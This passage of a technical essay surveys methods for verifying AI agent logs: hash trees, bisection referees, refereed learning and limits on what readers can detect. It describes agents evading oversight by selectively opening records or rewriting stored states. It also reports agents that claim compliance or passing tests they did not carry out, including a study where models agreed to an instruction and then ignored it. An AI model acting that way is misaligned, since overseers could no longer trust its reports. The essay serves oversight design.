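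A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a reader check part of a record against such a digest. Suppose the state has four blocks. The software hashes each block to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get a left-hand value, and h₃ and h₄ together to get a right-hand value. Hashing those two values together gives the root, which is all the reader needs to hold. To show that block 3 is genuine, whoever stores the state sends the reader block 3, h₄ and the left-hand value. The reader's software computes h₃ from the block, then the right-hand value, then the root, and compares this with the root it already has, which would be different if the block were false.

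Each doubling of the number of blocks adds one hash to the proof. With 2²⁰ blocks, just over a million, checking one takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, plus the block itself. If each block is 1,000 bytes, the reader can check any part of a one-gigabyte state while storing only 32 bytes. This method does better than the trade-off between proof length and note length allows only if the untrusted helper's computing power is limited, because a helper with unlimited power could find a false block with the right hash.

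The software can also check changes. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (Agrawal, Neu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute the root of a new state from the old root, the change, and a short proof about the parts of the state involved. Reader 160 therefore receives the chunk, two roots and the few entries that the chunk uses or changes. The software confirms that the entries belong to the old state and that the changes produce the new root, so the reader only has to judge whether the chunk justifies those changes. If the chunk changes ten entries, the proofs take at most 6,400 bytes, and only the software needs to read them.

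But a hash contains no usable summary of what it commits to. Reader 160 can't tell from the 32 bytes that the state contains an instruction about saved data. If the agent chooses which entries to open, it can open "tidy up old sessions" and leave out "keep all saved data", and the proof that the first entry is genuine will still be valid. A hash also doesn't make a record true, since a false entry can be hashed just as well as a true one.

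The readers can avoid the first problem if they know in advance where the relevant entry must be. Suppose the state lists files in alphabetical order, and each entry records whether the agent may delete that file. A reader who sees the agent delete a file can demand its entry. If there isn't one, the agent can prove it by opening the two entries it would fall between, as long as earlier readers kept the list in order. But unless all the saved data is in one folder, marking the right files takes the same judgement that was an obstacle to the algebraic proofs.

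Someone outside the agent's control should store each root as soon as the software computes it. If the agent could replace the roots after the run, it could rewrite an early state and recompute everything that follows.

### Finding the step that two parties dispute

With hashes, it also takes little computation to settle a dispute about a very long run. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a client that lacks the computing power to run a program and hires several servers to run it. The client is guaranteed the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

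Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain the idea behind the method. If two servers start in the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a step that they begin in the same state and end in different states. For a run of one million steps, a referee can find such a step by bisection:

1. Each server sends the hash of its state after step 500,000.
2. If the hashes match, the referee keeps the second half of the run. If they differ, the referee keeps the first half.
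3. The referee asks for the hashes at the middle of the part that remains, and continues until only one step is left.
4. The referee runs that step and sees which server got it wrong.

Suppose the servers' states differ from step 700,000 onwards. They match at 500,000, differ at 750,000, match at 625,000 and 687,500, and differ at 718,750. These five questions narrow the range from a million steps to 31,250. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 questions are enough to find the first step where the states differ, and the servers' answers add up to 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

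The honest server's hashes are all correct, so the state both servers agree on before the last remaining step is also correct. The referee can run the step from that state to expose the dishonest server. The referee needs only the parts of the state that the step uses, which the servers can reveal and prove with a hash tree. If the servers' states differ, match again, and then differ again, the search may miss the earliest disputed step, but any disputed step is enough to expose the dishonest server. Cross-examination also ends with a single step, but it relies on the accuser to find the error instead of letting the referee find it by comparing hashes.

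The servers need fewer rounds if they send more hashes in each. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) gives the number of rounds as log t / log c, for a run of t steps with c hashes at a time. With 100 hashes at a time, a million steps take three rounds and about 19 kilobytes.

Arun and colleagues adapted the method to training and running neural networks. Their referee first finds the disputed training step and then the disputed operation within it, such as a single matrix multiplication, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The servers can save just 20 states at each level of the search and recompute the rest when a dispute arises, which repeats less than 6% of the work.

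The main difficulty is that honest servers must get bit-for-bit identical results. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. It made a small Llama model about 60% slower on one common chip. A cryptographic proof that the computation was correct would add far more overhead, since it takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself.

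A referee could use this method on an agent's trajectory to confirm that a particular model produced the recorded actions from the recorded inputs and random numbers. But the referee can't regenerate replies from the outside world, because a web page may have changed since the agent read it and a user may answer differently the second time. The log therefore has to include every such reply, and readers have to trust the software that recorded it.

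Bisection can also help with judgements. Suppose two AI reviewers each read the whole log, write their own version of the state after every chunk, and disagree at the end. Within eight questions, a referee can find a chunk that they began in agreement and finished in disagreement. If the state is in a hash tree, the referee can then compare the two roots, ask for the two values beneath each, and follow the ones that differ. Agrawal and colleagues use this search to find where two accounts of a blockchain's history diverge. With 2²⁰ blocks, it takes 20 more questions to reach one disputed entry. A person can then settle a disagreement about a million words by reading that entry and one chunk, which takes about 21 minutes.

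This works only if the two reviewers write identical states whenever they mean the same thing. "Keep all saved data" and "do not delete saved data" have different hashes, so reviewers choosing their own words would seem to disagree in chunk 1. They need fixed forms with few choices, and the more a state depends on interpretation, the harder such a form is to design.

At least one server must also be honest. If all the servers return the same false result, the client has no dispute to investigate and accepts the result. Two copies of one model could easily make the same mistake about an instruction, and the referee would not detect it.

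### Asking an expert a single question

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the approach to questions about quality. A learner wants to know which of two models is more accurate, but finding the truth is expensive. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction requires a laboratory experiment. Two competing provers, one of them honest, know more about the models and the truth than the learner does.

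In the simplest version, the learner picks random test cases and asks both provers for the models' predictions and the true answers. If the provers give the same values, the learner uses them. If they differ anywhere, the learner checks one disputed value and from then on believes whichever prover was right. The learner runs at most one experiment, however many cases there are.

Random cases are not enough when the models are almost equally good. If they give different answers on only one input in a billion, a random sample will almost certainly include no input on which they differ. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the provers supply random cases on which the models disagree and let the learner confirm that they were chosen fairly. For yes-or-no errors and equally likely inputs, the learner can then, with high probability, choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that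 of the better one, while still checking the correct answer for only one input. With a single prover, the learner would have to check almost every possible input. However, the provers may need to query the models exponentially many times, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this.

The learner also needs some control over which cases it checks. If it can get the truth only for cases that arrive at random, it needs at least 1/η cases to get within η of the better model's error rate. For a margin of one percentage point, that is at least 100 cases. An organisation that wants to save its experts' time should therefore let the dispute determine which passage they read.

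For piecewise review, the truth that is expensive to obtain would be an expert's verdict on a passage. Cho and Sun's bound required 2,350 verdicts rather than one because their theorem allows for the possibility that neither AI is honest. The one-verdict guarantee assumes that one AI is honest and that it makes no mistakes. Suppose an honest AI mispredicts the experts' verdict on 10 of 1,000 passages, and a dishonest one lies about 20 others. They disagree on 30 passages, so an organisation that checks one of these at random has a one in three chance of siding with the liar. Checking several disputed passages would make this much less likely.

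### What no reader of the log can see

All of these methods assume that the evidence is somewhere in the record. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains what happens when it isn't. Every observer has what Mahran calls a partition, a division of the possible situations into groups whose members look the same to that observer. An observer's verdict depends only on what they perceive, so it must be the same for every situation in a group. Several observers together can separate two situations only if at least one of them can, so adding another observer helps only if the newcomer can separate two situations that looked the same to everyone before.

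Suppose an agent writes "all tests passed" in its log whether or not it ran the tests. A thousand perfect readers of that log could determine whether the tests ran no better than one could. A record of the commands the computer actually ran would let even a single reader tell the two cases apart. Real readers make mistakes, so a second reader of the log can still catch what the first missed, but has no new evidence to work from.

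Mahran's result is about what observers could tell if they combined everything they saw. Chu and Shen's two agents together had all the evidence about the connector, but they still had to exchange it. The partitions determine whether the readers together have the evidence, and communication complexity measures how many bits they must exchange to combine it.

Mahran also considers an agent that controls one source of evidence, such as its own account of its reasoning. The agent can use that source to pass off one situation as another only if every source outside its control looks the same in both. This holds if the evaluator compares the sources and the other sources remain accurate. A log that the agent cannot write to adds evidence outside its control, but a longer explanation from the agent does not.

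Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested how much people can tell from an agent's text alone. Users told six models to open 50 files one at a time. When the users put no further emphasis on the method, the models followed the instruction in none of 60 sessions. They usually agreed to it, then processed the files in a batch instead. Nine people who read only the models' text then judged 29 pairs of sessions from the study. The model had complied in 15 cases, and the majority recognised none of them. AI judges with the same text were right 40–53% of the time on average, while software that read the logs of tool calls was right at least 95% of the time. Shin excluded a tenth rater who knew about the tool calls, so the study doesn't show how well a person with the logs would do.

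The raters recognised none of 15, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they leaned towards another answer as well as lacking evidence. The AI judges did somewhat better than chance, so the text did contain some clues. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions more often. But if an agent writes the same text whether or not it opened the files, no reader can tell from that text whether it opened them.

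The same models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of the sessions where users asked for one, so getting agents to write down their assumptions and reasons may be fairly easy. The tool software should keep its own log of what the agents did.

Some properties don't show up in any record of a single run. Suppose an assistant serves several companies, and gives one of them a delivery address that belongs to another. If the address looks plausible, nobody can tell from the conversation that it is wrong. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any reader of one record:

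balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks that the reader catches and the share of clean records that the reader passes. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the records of leaks differ from clean ones. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they look alike, in which case no reader can do better than chance.

AI readers also missed leaks they could have caught. When the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type where the address should be, a 20-line program caught every case, but nine models averaged 60.9%. In a separate comparison, telling models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the leaked value was plausible, models that imagined a second run in which the other company's data had changed were right 50.4% of the time. With a real second run and a rule for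 comparing the two runs, they were right 90% of the time.

To run this test, an organisation has to save a full state from which the agent can restart, because a state can't be restored from a hash. If the agent's answers vary at random, one extra run is not enough. Xu shows that detecting a difference of size ε in how often the agent gives an answer takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². For a difference of five percentage points, this is some multiple of 400 runs.

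### The records to keep

The sizes in the table assume 20 words for an instruction or assumption, 20 bits for an address in the million-word log, and 32 bytes for a hash. Readers can pass along the root of a hash tree instead of a long list, and check each entry they need against it using up to 640 bytes of hashes.

| Property to check | What each step must pass on | Size | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
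| No action breaks an instruction still in force | Open obligations, with the passage that created each one | 20 words and 20 bits each | Readers who add and remove entries, and whoever decides which entries apply to an action |
| The agent confirmed or reported everything it took for granted | Assumptions relied on, with the actions that depend on them | 20 words each, and 20 bits for each action | The agent to disclose its assumptions, or a reader to notice them |
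| Every fact matches its source | The address and hash of each source | 20 bits and 32 bytes for each fact | The software that recorded the source, and the source itself |
| A count or balance is right | Cumulative totals | About 20 bits each | Readers or software that recognise each event |
| Each chunk starts where the last one ended | The root of the state's hash tree | 32 bytes | The hash function, and whoever stores the roots |
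| The model really produced the recorded actions | A hash of the state after each step, with all outside replies in the log | 32 bytes a step, besides the replies | One honest party among those who rerun the model, and the software that recorded the replies |
| The agent did what its text describes | Tool calls, in a log that the agent cannot write to | Grows with the number of calls | The software that keeps the log |
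| One customer's data did not affect another's answers | A saved state from which a second run can start | The full state in storage, with a 32-byte root in the notes | Whoever carries out and compares the runs |
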